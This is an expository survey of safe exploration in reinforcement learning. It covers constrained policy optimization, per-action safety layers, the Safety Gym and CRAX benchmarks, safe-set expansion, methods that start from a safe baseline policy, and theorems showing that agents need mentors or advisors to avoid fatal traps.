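Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy during training from exceeding the cost limit by much. Before each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d and whose difference from the current policy is at most a small amount δ. CPO calculates its penalty weight from scratch at each update, so the limit can affect an update while the agent is still within it. If the current policy has a cost of 24, CPO will reject a change that it predicts would raise the cost to 26.

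The predictions are approximate, and Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far wrong they can be. If CPO solves each update exactly, the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's actions for one step. For common settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.1, a limit of 25 comes with a guarantee of 165. The proof shows that smaller updates are safer, but at practical settings it promises very little.

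In the original paper's experiments, CPO did much better than this worst case. It brought costs almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same advantages often overshot. However, if CPO's first policy isn't already within the limit, it has to recover from a violation like any other method. When no small update can satisfy the limit, it ignores reward and makes the change that cuts cost fastest.

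### Correcting each action

Both methods so far limit a policy's average cost. A controller that must never let a machine overheat needs something stricter, and Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a *safety layer* that checks each action before the agent takes it. The layer contains a simple model of how an action a changes a safety reading c, such as a temperature:

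c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

A small neural network estimates g(s), which is how much the reading changes per unit of action in state s. Suppose a data centre is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and each unit of action adds 2 degrees. If the agent proposes an action of 0.8, the model predicts 25.6 degrees. The safety layer replaces the proposal with the nearest action that keeps the temperature within the limit, which is 0.5.

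Dalal and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks in which an agent had to move a ball or a spaceship without touching the walls. They trained ten agents on each task and ran a test episode after every training episode. No test episode ended in a violation when the agents had the safety layer. When the researchers instead penalized agents for coming near the walls, a significant share of test episodes ended in violations for each of the six margins they tried. The safety layer also sped up learning, and the spaceship agents learned their tasks only when they had it.

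To train the model, the researchers first collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode whenever the agent hit a wall. They intended these episodes to represent the logs of an existing plant, where a cautious backup controller takes over when a reading gets too high. A company that has such logs can train the model without new accidents, but one without them has to let its machine act at random first. The reported count of zero excludes the random episodes.

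Dalal and colleagues also restrict their claim to systems in which correcting one or a few actions is enough to avoid harm. The gas turbine that Hans and colleagues simulated is not such a system, because damage can become unavoidable several steps before it shows. A layer that checks only one step ahead would not detect the problem until it was too late to prevent the damage.

A reliable check on the agent's actions can prevent violations much better than a penalty. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two using the same one-step prediction of danger. On a simulated quadrotor drone, a Lagrangian penalty led to violation rates of up to 35%, even with the best version of the agent saved during training, while overriding the dangerous actions led to no violations, by construction.

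Recent action-correction methods also interfere less with learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies a safety layer that dampened any movement near a boundary, including movement away from it. The new version corrects only actions that bring the robot closer. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, robots learned faster with this version, and violations stayed close to zero. The basic method needs equations for both the robot and its constraints, and its guarantee assumes that these are exact. The equations for the air hockey task left out motor torque and the low-level controller, which the researchers think may explain some small violations during fast movements. An extension learns the constraints from data but allows some unsafe exploration early on.

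### Safety Gym

By 2019, researchers had several such algorithms but no shared way to compare them, so Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym. Its simulated robots are a simple point-like robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it must stay out of marked danger zones and avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels give 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

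Each unsafe step adds 1 to an episode's cost, and the researchers set the limit at an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They measured the final policy's reward and cost, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost of all training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. The point robot and the car trained for 10 million steps, so a run at this rate would include 250,000 unsafe steps, which is tolerable when the robots are only bumping into simulated vases.

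They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms with no safety limit, against Lagrangian versions of both and against CPO. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
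| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the final excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but failed to meet the limit in almost every environment. This reversed the earlier finding of Achiam, who worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors in harder environments. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that had made CPO more cautious in the 2017 experiments, so the two papers did not test quite the same algorithm. None of the methods taught Doggo to walk both usefully and safely.

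The cost rate counts all the harm done in training, which makes it more informative than a final score, but it can obscure large differences between episodes. An agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, but breaks the limit in half of its episodes. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also note that a very long run can make high costs early in training barely affect the average.

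### Violations that final scores hide

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, introduced a successor that runs on graphics processors, at up to 180 times the peak speed of the most widely used earlier benchmark. This speed let them train each agent for 500 million steps and run each experiment ten times, compared with three for Ray and colleagues. The extra runs matter because with only three, the margin of error on a final score in CRAX averaged about 40% of the score.

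They measured *cumulative violation*, which is the cost above the limit, averaged over training and divided by the limit. The agent that alternates between 0 and 50 would score 0.5, and the one that stays at 25 would score 0. They reported it for four methods on the easiest level of each of their eight tasks.

In one task, Humanoid Velocity, a simulated humanoid has to move forward without breaking a speed limit, and its cost may not exceed 25 per episode. All four methods met the cost limit at the end of training. The plain Lagrangian method finished with a cost of 12, its PID version with 14, and P3O, which raises its penalty step by step after violations, with 19. These final costs don't show that all three methods had exceeded the limit during training. P3O's overshoot, averaged over the whole of training, was larger than the limit.

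The fourth, FOCOPS, restricts each policy update much as CPO does. It never exceeded the speed limit, probably because it barely learned to move. Its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for the Lagrangian method. Tomilin and colleagues did not report cumulative violation for two other methods, both of which finished above the limit. CRPO, which switches between raising reward and cutting cost, ended at a cost of 29, and Sauté, which shows the agent how much of its cost allowance is left, ended at 480.

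In two of CRAX's eight tasks, none of the four methods ever broke the limit, but even ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, finished within it there. In the tasks of pushing a block and circling a point, every method broke the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues say violations happen because an agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

### Underestimated costs

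Besides late penalties, another cause of these violations is that agents tend to underestimate the cost of their actions, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. An agent over its limit looks for actions with low estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. For example, if two actions each cost 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Later estimates build on this one, so the error spreads to other states.

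During training, the estimated costs for both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method were consistently lower than the actual averages over 1,000 episodes. This matters particularly for CPO, which uses predicted costs to decide which updates are safe.

Their remedy, *MICE*, gives the agent a memory of unsafe states it has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. Intrinsic fear is similar, but MICE stores unsafe states from the most recent policy, so that the memory matches what the agent is now likely to do. A correction factor shrinks the extra cost when estimates become too high. Adding a fixed amount everywhere worked less well. It reduced reward, and agents broke the limit more often with 5 added than with 3.

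Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. MICE greatly reduced violations in the navigation tasks without lowering reward. In the running tasks, they reported no violations during training, meaning that average cost never rose above the limit of 25. The agents could still take unsafe steps within that limit, and they needed to, because the memory starts out empty. These results are good evidence that an agent can learn from a small amount of permitted harm without exceeding its limit. MICE doesn't help when no harm is permitted and the agent has no earlier data.

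### Objections and replies

Someone has to foresee each kind of harm and write a cost for it, and an agent that keeps every stated limit might still do damage that nobody foresaw. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constraints only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that agents can learn costs from human judgments, just as they can learn rewards, and conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do may make this easier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) follows this approach by learning a cost function from preferences and then training an agent on it with an ordinary Lagrangian method. A learned constraint therefore doesn't by itself prevent violations during training. Some critics regard constraints as part of the agent's objective, which would make writing them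 an alignment problem.

A limit on average cost can also permit an individual disaster. Chance constraints and limits at every step could prevent this in principle, but rare events are hard to measure. If a policy kills someone once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 30 episodes will contain no death 99.7% of the time, and the algorithm will record a cost of zero. Choosing a different limit doesn't fix this, because the algorithm lacks information about the danger itself. Tomilin and colleagues tested only limits on expected cost, which they describe as the most common kind.

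The third objection is that agents still learn which states are unsafe by entering them. Ray and colleagues largely accept this. They write that standard algorithms without a model or a memory of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", and they recommend research on agents that have one or the other. For minor harms, a limit above zero is reasonable, since the agent can use the unsafe events it is allowed to learn what to avoid. For a death or a wrecked power station, the limit has to be zero, so the agent needs to know about the danger before its first trial. Gao and colleagues suggest filling a self-driving car's memory from existing recordings, because collecting unsafe states on the road would be far too expensive. Other methods start with a policy already known to be safe.

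## The view that exploration should spread outward from what is known to be safe

Penalties and limits cannot help an agent anticipate a danger it has never encountered, so many researchers in robotics and control give it some knowledge of what is safe before its first action, such as a place where it cannot come to harm or a controller that already works. The agent then explores by gradually extending what it knows to be safe, while staying within it. Novice helicopter pilots do the same when they practise low enough to land after cutting the power.

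### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel turned the pilot's habit into a rule that later papers call *returnability*: the agent may explore only where it will probably still be able to get home. Skiers follow this rule when they stay out of a valley that has no lift. To make it exact, imagine that the agent's owner may recall it at a random moment, perhaps because fuel is running low. A policy is *δ-safe* if the agent has a plan for returning such that

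P(the agent gets home from wherever it is at the recall) ≥ δ

The owner chooses δ, the minimum acceptable probability of staying safe. At δ = 0.95, a helicopter may fail to land safely in up to one experiment in twenty. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require δ = 1, because an unlucky run of events can always break a physical system.

The probability accounts for the agent's ignorance as well as chance. Suppose a robot can cross a river and knows that one of the two bridges back will hold and the other will collapse, but not which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of picking it, so crossing is unsafe for any δ above 0.5.

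Uncertainty about the environment also makes the problem hard to solve, because the agent needs a single plan for getting home that works well across all the environments it considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem.

Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by replacing all the possible environments with one average environment and then applying a correction. Averaging alone would be dangerous. Suppose the only way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal odds. In the average environment the door opens on half of all attempts, so ten tries would almost certainly get the agent through, but there is really a 50% chance that it never opens. The correction lowers the estimated chance of return for every action whose effects the agent is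 unsure about. It subtracts 0.5 for each attempt at the door, which brings the estimate down to zero. The true chance is 50%, so the method is too cautious here, but Moldovan and Abbeel proved that it never overestimates the chance of return if the agent's beliefs are sound. The agent first works out the best plan for getting home, then the best exploration policy that keeps the corrected estimate above δ. Standard methods solve both steps efficiently.

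In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel tried this approach on a grid of terrain with heights from 1 to 5. The robot could drop down any cliff but could climb only one level at a time, and it saw only the cells next to it. An R-max explorer, which assumes unseen ground is good, jumped down into an area it could not leave. The cautious explorer mapped the whole region from which it could return. It would accept a drop once it had seen another way back up.

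In the 2012 paper's simulation of exploring Martian terrain, the safe method also explored better than classical methods. Caution does not always reduce how much an agent learns, because a rover that gets trapped learns nothing more about the rest of the map.

### Harmless now, unavoidable later

A *safe set* consists of the states and actions from which the agent knows it can remain safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A task in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) illustrates the difference. Something like a cart moves along a track and must stay between positions −20 and 20. At each step the position changes by the current speed, and the controller can change the speed by at most 2.

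Suppose the cart is at position 5 and moving right at speed 5. If the controller leaves the speed alone, the cart reaches position 10 at speed 5 and can still brake in time, turning round at 19. If the controller adds 1 to the speed, the cart reaches position 10 at speed 6. Even with full braking, it then moves to 16, 20 and 22, past the limit of 20. The extra unit of speed did no harm when it was added, 15 units from the limit, but it made a violation three steps after position 10 unavoidable.

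Yang and colleagues call their safe set a *feasible zone*. Every state in the zone must satisfy the constraint, and every action in it must lead to a state where the agent can take another action in the zone. An agent that stays inside therefore always has a safe action available. This works best when actions have predictable effects, because small risks add up over many actions.

### How a safe set grows

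*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) shows how an agent can enlarge a safe set of states without leaving it. The agent is given information about where each action leads but not about which states are safe. It starts in a *seed*, a small set of states that its designers know to be safe. The method also assumes that safety changes from state to state at no more than a known rate L.

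A rover moves along a straight line, and its safety margin must not fall below zero. The margin might be how much steeper the ground could get before the rover tips over. At position 0 the margin is 6, and it can fall by at most 2 per metre, so everywhere within 3 metres is safe, even though the rover has not been there. The rover then drives to position 2 and measures a margin of 5. From there the margin cannot reach zero for at least another 2.5 metres, so the safe stretch now extends to position 4.5.

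In general, the agent counts a state s as safe if some state s′ already in the safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible margin at s′, d is the distance between the two states, and h is the threshold, which is zero for the rover. If the rover's reading of 5 could be too high by 1, then l is 4 and the safe stretch ends at 4 metres instead of 4.5.

Suppose the margin actually falls by 1 per metre from position 2 onward, so that danger begins at position 7. If readings are exact, a measurement at 4.5 extends the safe stretch to 5.75, and one at 5.75 extends it to 6.375. Each new reading extends the safe stretch by half the remaining distance to the danger, so the rover keeps getting closer without entering it. If readings are noisy, the rover has to stop a little short of the danger.

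A new state must have a safe margin, and the agent must be able to reach it from its safe set and return through safe states. This rules out a hollow that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. From the states that qualify, the agent picks out those where a favourable measurement could expand the safe set. It drives to the one with the most uncertain margin by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and recalculates the set. It stops when no such states remain, or when its uncertainty about them falls below a chosen tolerance.

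Turchetta and colleagues estimate the lowest plausible margins with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every unvisited place a best estimate and a range. The range is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. They prove that with high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state, and that it eventually maps everything any method could safely reach, up to the tolerance.

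### What limits the growth

Turchetta's agent knows in advance where its actions lead, which many robots do not. Yang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the agent knows the safety limits but is unsure what its actions will do. The agent starts with an *uncertain model*, which lists every state that might follow each action. It may take an action only if it can stay safe after every possible outcome.

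The agent can gather data only inside its feasible zone, but the zone can grow only if the model becomes more precise outside it. The method therefore alternates between finding the largest zone that the current model supports and using data from that zone to rule out outcomes inconsistent with the data. Eventually the zone stops growing and the model stops improving, which Yang and colleagues call the *equilibrium* of safe exploration. They also proved that a zone can't grow beyond the largest one its model supports unless data from inside it provide information about what happens outside. Some assumption of smoothness is therefore necessary.

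The method caused no safety violations in three simulated tasks. After 8 rounds on the cart task, it had found the entire truly safe zone. For a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, it found 96% of the zone after 10 rounds. For a pendulum, it found only 52%, perhaps partly because the algorithm removes impossible outcomes only approximately. Removing all of them is another NP-hard problem. Even the approximate version takes time that grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so it suits small problems.

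Gaussian processes are slow because the time they need grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes about eight times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their program keeps running totals for each cell of a map, and a new measurement changes only the totals of cells close to it, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

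Murali and colleagues tested their method on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, treating slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the cells. The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and caused no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and caused one. They report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier one, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so this comparison is unreliable. The new method expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. On a real rover, the extra driving could outweigh the savings in computing time.

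### Starting from a safe but mediocre policy

A helicopter has too many states for a program to list. However, engineers often have a controller that flies it safely but not very well. An agent can explore outward from that controller's behavior.

García and Fernández did this with an algorithm called *PI-SRL*. It first copies the existing controller by storing examples of states and the actions the controller chose in them. A new state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one. The agent then adds small random changes to the stored actions to look for better ones. Whenever it enters an unknown state, the existing controller takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The agent learns only from episodes that score nearly as well as the best so far, so a bad episode can't spoil what it has already learned.

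The size of the random changes determines how much risk the agent takes. In a simulated hovering task, García and Fernández found that a moderate size caused no crashes in 5,000 flights, but the agent lost 180 million points. Making the changes ten times larger reduced the loss to 76 million but caused some crashes. The method that had won the 2009 reinforcement learning competition on this task lost 71 million points and crashed considerably more often. In a car-parking task, the best-scoring version of PI-SRL collided about 79 times in 500 attempts, while a version with no collisions barely improved on the controller it had copied. Starting from safe behavior made learning less dangerous, but the agent still could not learn to perform well without some accidents.

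PI-SRL has no proof that it keeps to a safety limit. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) provides one for its own method, in constrained MDPs small enough to list in a table. The agent must be given a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit. At first it follows only this baseline. Once it has enough data, it chooses new policies using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. The optimism encourages it to try unfamiliar actions, but it can include one only if the policy's pessimistic cost estimate stays within the limit.

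The agent has to follow the baseline policy for longer when that policy's cost is closer to the limit. The number of baseline episodes required by the proof grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two. With a limit of 3, a baseline cost of 0.6 leaves a gap of 2.4. A baseline cost of 1.8 leaves a gap of 1.2 and requires four times as many episodes.

In simulations of a three-state task and a media-streaming device, DOPE kept every policy within the limit, while an algorithm without pessimistic cost estimates did not. An older algorithm with such estimates also kept within the limit, but its estimates were so pessimistic that it used the baseline policy for long periods. Bura and colleagues obtained the baseline by solving the task with a stricter limit, which they could do because they had built the simulation. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine would have to get a safe policy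 some other way.

Wendl and colleagues take the policy from a simulator or recorded data, and their algorithm, *SOOPER*, uses neural networks to handle larger problems. Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come in the episode if the agent takes that action and then hands over to the old policy. It adds this estimate to the cost already incurred. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 10 so far, the agent can go ahead if the estimate is 12, but the old policy takes over if the estimate is 16, because the total would be 26.

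The agent does its riskier practice inside a learned model of the environment. A practice run ends whenever the old policy would have to take over, and the agent receives as reward a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. Wendl and colleagues proved that with high probability every episode's policy respects the limit on expected cost, and that the average reward lost by learning shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes that the old policy is safe under every version of the environment the agent initially considers possible, and that the true environment is one of them.

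SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks in which the old policy came from an environment with different physics. It was the only method compared that stayed within the limit throughout training on all five. It also worked from camera images, and from a policy trained on two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. The car started with a policy from a simulator and learned on the track. In five repetitions, it ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the starting policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that a physical machine can improve a mediocre policy without a dangerous early phase. However, the limit applies to expected total cost, so it still allows some collisions. The method also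 relies on a reset after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an unsolved problem.

### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

Suppose the rover's margin can fall by 3 per metre, but its designers assumed a maximum of 2. At 2.5 metres from the start, the rover would calculate a margin of at least 1, when the true figure could be −1.5. The method would not detect this error before the rover set off. A sheer cliff is worse because the margin there has no maximum rate of change. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no agent can guarantee safety without prior knowledge if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

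Designers can assume a higher rate to be careful, but then the agent may hardly explore at all. In the cart task, the true value of the smoothness constant was 1.73. When Yang and colleagues used 1.90, the agent still found the whole zone but needed 10 rounds instead of 8. At 2.00, it found only about 1% of the zone. The coarse grid probably explains why the drop was so sudden, since outcomes two cells apart become possible for neighbouring states at exactly 2.00. But there was also a large drop in the pendulum task, which used a different grid. Raising the constant from 3 to 4 cut the share of the zone found from 52% to 9%.

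Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. This is hard to do when nobody knows the true value. If the agent makes no progress, the estimate may be too high, or the agent may really be surrounded by danger. They also suggest estimating the constant from the steepest changes in recorded data. That helps if the data cover the difficult places, but a cautious machine collects data mostly from easy ones.

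In the Mars test, Murali and colleagues used the same smoothness constant as on their randomly generated grid, so the absence of violations doesn't establish that the terrain met the assumption behind their guarantee. They also set the competing method's confidence level by hand, so it's hard to say whether its one violation came from a flaw in the method or an unsuitable setting.

A better reply to the objection is that the model can be wrong as long as it errs towards caution. Yang and colleagues show that the agent stays safe if the worst outcome in its model is at least as bad as what really happens. Engineers therefore need a reliable upper bound rather than an exact rate, and the physics of a motor or vehicle often provides that bound. But for an agent that answers medical questions, it is unclear what "distance" between two situations would mean, and a small change of wording could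 turn safe advice into dangerous advice.

Methods that start from a safe policy depend on a similar assumption, that the policy will remain safe in the conditions the agent meets. García and Fernández tested this in their parking task. They copied a controller that never hit anything, then tripled the random noise in the car's steering and motor. The copied policy collided repeatedly, even when the agent did not explore.

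### Safe ground that the agent cannot reach

Suppose the ground is unsafe between positions 7 and 8 but safe beyond 8. The rover stops just before 7, even if the best sampling site is at 9. It can't cross the gap safely, and it can't tell from readings on the near side that the far side is safe. Turchetta and colleagues' guarantee allows this outcome because it covers only ground that the agent can safely reach from its seed, but a stricter standard would require the rover to enter a dangerous state.

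Yang and colleagues note that an agent could explore the far side if it restarted there, but someone would have to take it across. Requiring that the agent be able to return also rules out some worthwhile one-way trips. In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent's goal lies in the region from which it can return. That assumption makes sense for a robot that has to come home, but not for a probe sent on a one-way mission.

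A limit on total cost is more flexible because it lets the agent cross a mildly dangerous area. SOOPER can enter states that the old policy would avoid, provided that the estimated total cost stays within the limit. This is useful when crossing risks only a few bumps, but if a single fall would destroy the rover, the limit must be zero and the rover cannot cross the gap.

### Where the first safe knowledge comes from

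Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe, and Bura and colleagues say the agent needs a known safe policy if it must never break its limit. Starting with too little knowledge can be almost as bad as starting with none. In the cart task, Yang and colleagues varied how much the agent initially knew about the area around the cart's resting point. When it knew the exact effect of only one action at that point, it found 0.04% of the safe zone. When it knew the exact effects of the three gentlest actions in every state within two cells of that point, it found the entire safe zone.

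The requirement is often less demanding than it sounds. Turchetta's method can start from one safe state where the agent can stay put, and a parked rover may already be in one. In the unicycle task, the agent did not know the exact effects of its actions anywhere, but it started with states far from the obstacle and heading away from it, which were safe even under a vague model. When engineers understand a robot's mechanics, they can specify plausible ranges for its mass and friction and let the agent prepare for the worst case.

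An agent that starts with a poor policy can still learn, but it has more accidents. When García and Fernández gave the PI-SRL algorithm a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally, it still learned to fly almost optimally, though it crashed more during training than when it started from a safe policy. When it started from a policy that crashed on nearly every flight, it improved but got stuck at a lower level of performance.

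A new machine in an unfamiliar place may have no records, no trustworthy simulator and no controller to copy. The agent then needs help while it learns from someone who can recognise danger.

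## The view that no learner can avoid traps unaided

The argument that a learner needs outside help starts from two imaginary worlds. In both, an agent stands at a fork where it must go left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 per round for as long as it lives. Going left is fatal in the first world, and going right is fatal in the second. Until the agent moves, the two worlds look the same. If it goes left with probability p, it dies with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's chance of dying is 50% or more. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent has nothing to learn from before its first move.

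In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of environments to explain how a *trap* affects a learner. A trap is a state or set of states from which an agent can never recover good performance. Regret is the expected total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Theorists usually say that an agent learns its environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If a wrong turn at the fork lost the agent one round's reward and it could then go back, its regret would never exceed 1, however many rounds it played. When the wrong turn is fatal, expected regret in one of the two worlds is at least 500 over 1,000 rounds and 500,000 over a million, so the average loss per round never falls below a half.

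The argument is that an unaided learner cannot be guaranteed to avoid traps. Real hazards often look dangerous, so an agent that already knows something about cliffs can do better than guess. Kosoy does not consider prior knowledge a strong assumption, since people have it for any task they can do. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to write down formally, so Kosoy prefers to have a person available while the agent learns.

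### Assuming the problem away

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no permanent traps. Some of it assumes an ergodic environment, where an agent that takes a wrong turn loses time but can always come back. Other work assumes that the environment resets after each episode, so an agent that dies in the first of 1,000 episodes can choose differently in the rest and lose only that one.

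Theorists can also allow traps but relax the standard by comparing the agent with the best policy available from its current state. By that standard a dead agent performs perfectly, because no policy could do better from its position. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret by this standard, if designed for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless the agent can train in a simulation that captures every detail that matters.

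### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, in general, an agent can't reach even the easy target of doing well from its present position without getting itself killed.

In their setting, the agent picks an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets, and it may follow any rule a computer program could calculate, including rules that have random outcomes or depend on the full history. The *value* of a policy is its expected return from the current step on, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1.

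An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the gap's average over time shrinks to zero.

An *event* is anything that would show up in the complete record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. An event stays *accessible* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some positive number ε. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible.

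The theorem also requires that, in the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the *No Heaven* assumption. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not receive it nearly all the time.

Under that assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or stops having regular opportunities to happen. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent will either be destroyed or end up unable to destroy itself even if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane, for example, has little or no control over it.

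The proof depends on showing that the agent can never permanently abandon a plan. Suppose it abandons one after nine attempts with poor results. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly up to this point, but in which a tenth attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, and it can't do so without making the tenth attempt. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at one of those plans carries even a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of survival falls towards zero.

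One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### Agents with weaker guarantees

The theorem concerns what eventually happens and gives no time limit, so an agent of this kind could run safely for longer than anyone needs it. It also covers only agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. An agent that starts with a known safe set, or with a trusted limit on how fast danger can increase, has ruled out many of those environments. Ordinary deep learning agents such as Rainbow don't have this guarantee of optimality either, so the theorem doesn't show that they will fall into traps, though they may well do so.

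A *Bayesian* agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, may decide that exploring is no longer worth it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn anything drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

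AIXI, a theoretical agent that reasons this way about all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. It may miss a reward it would have found on the next attempt, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the alternative. But its safety depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and its first exploratory action could still be fatal.

### Asking a mentor

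Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal than optimality. Their agent, Mentee, only has to do as well in the long run as its mentor, a trusted person or program that can choose actions for it. Most of the time, Mentee takes whatever action maximises its expected reward given its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to the mentor and observes the result.

Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so, either about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of a handover falls to zero and that Mentee's expected reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

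Cohen and colleagues tested their agent, Mentee, on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell could contain a reward dispenser or a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. A mentor therefore doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it stays out of traps. But Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that its exploration is as safe as its mentor.

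Kosoy's method checks the agent's other actions too. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how an *advisor* behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small fixed chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and works out the best action under it. The agent takes that action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the advisor.

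At the fork, the agent needs to delegate to the advisor only once. It cannot tell which way is safe, so it lets the advisor choose. If the advisor goes right, the agent can rule out the world in which going right is fatal, because the advisor would never go right in that world.

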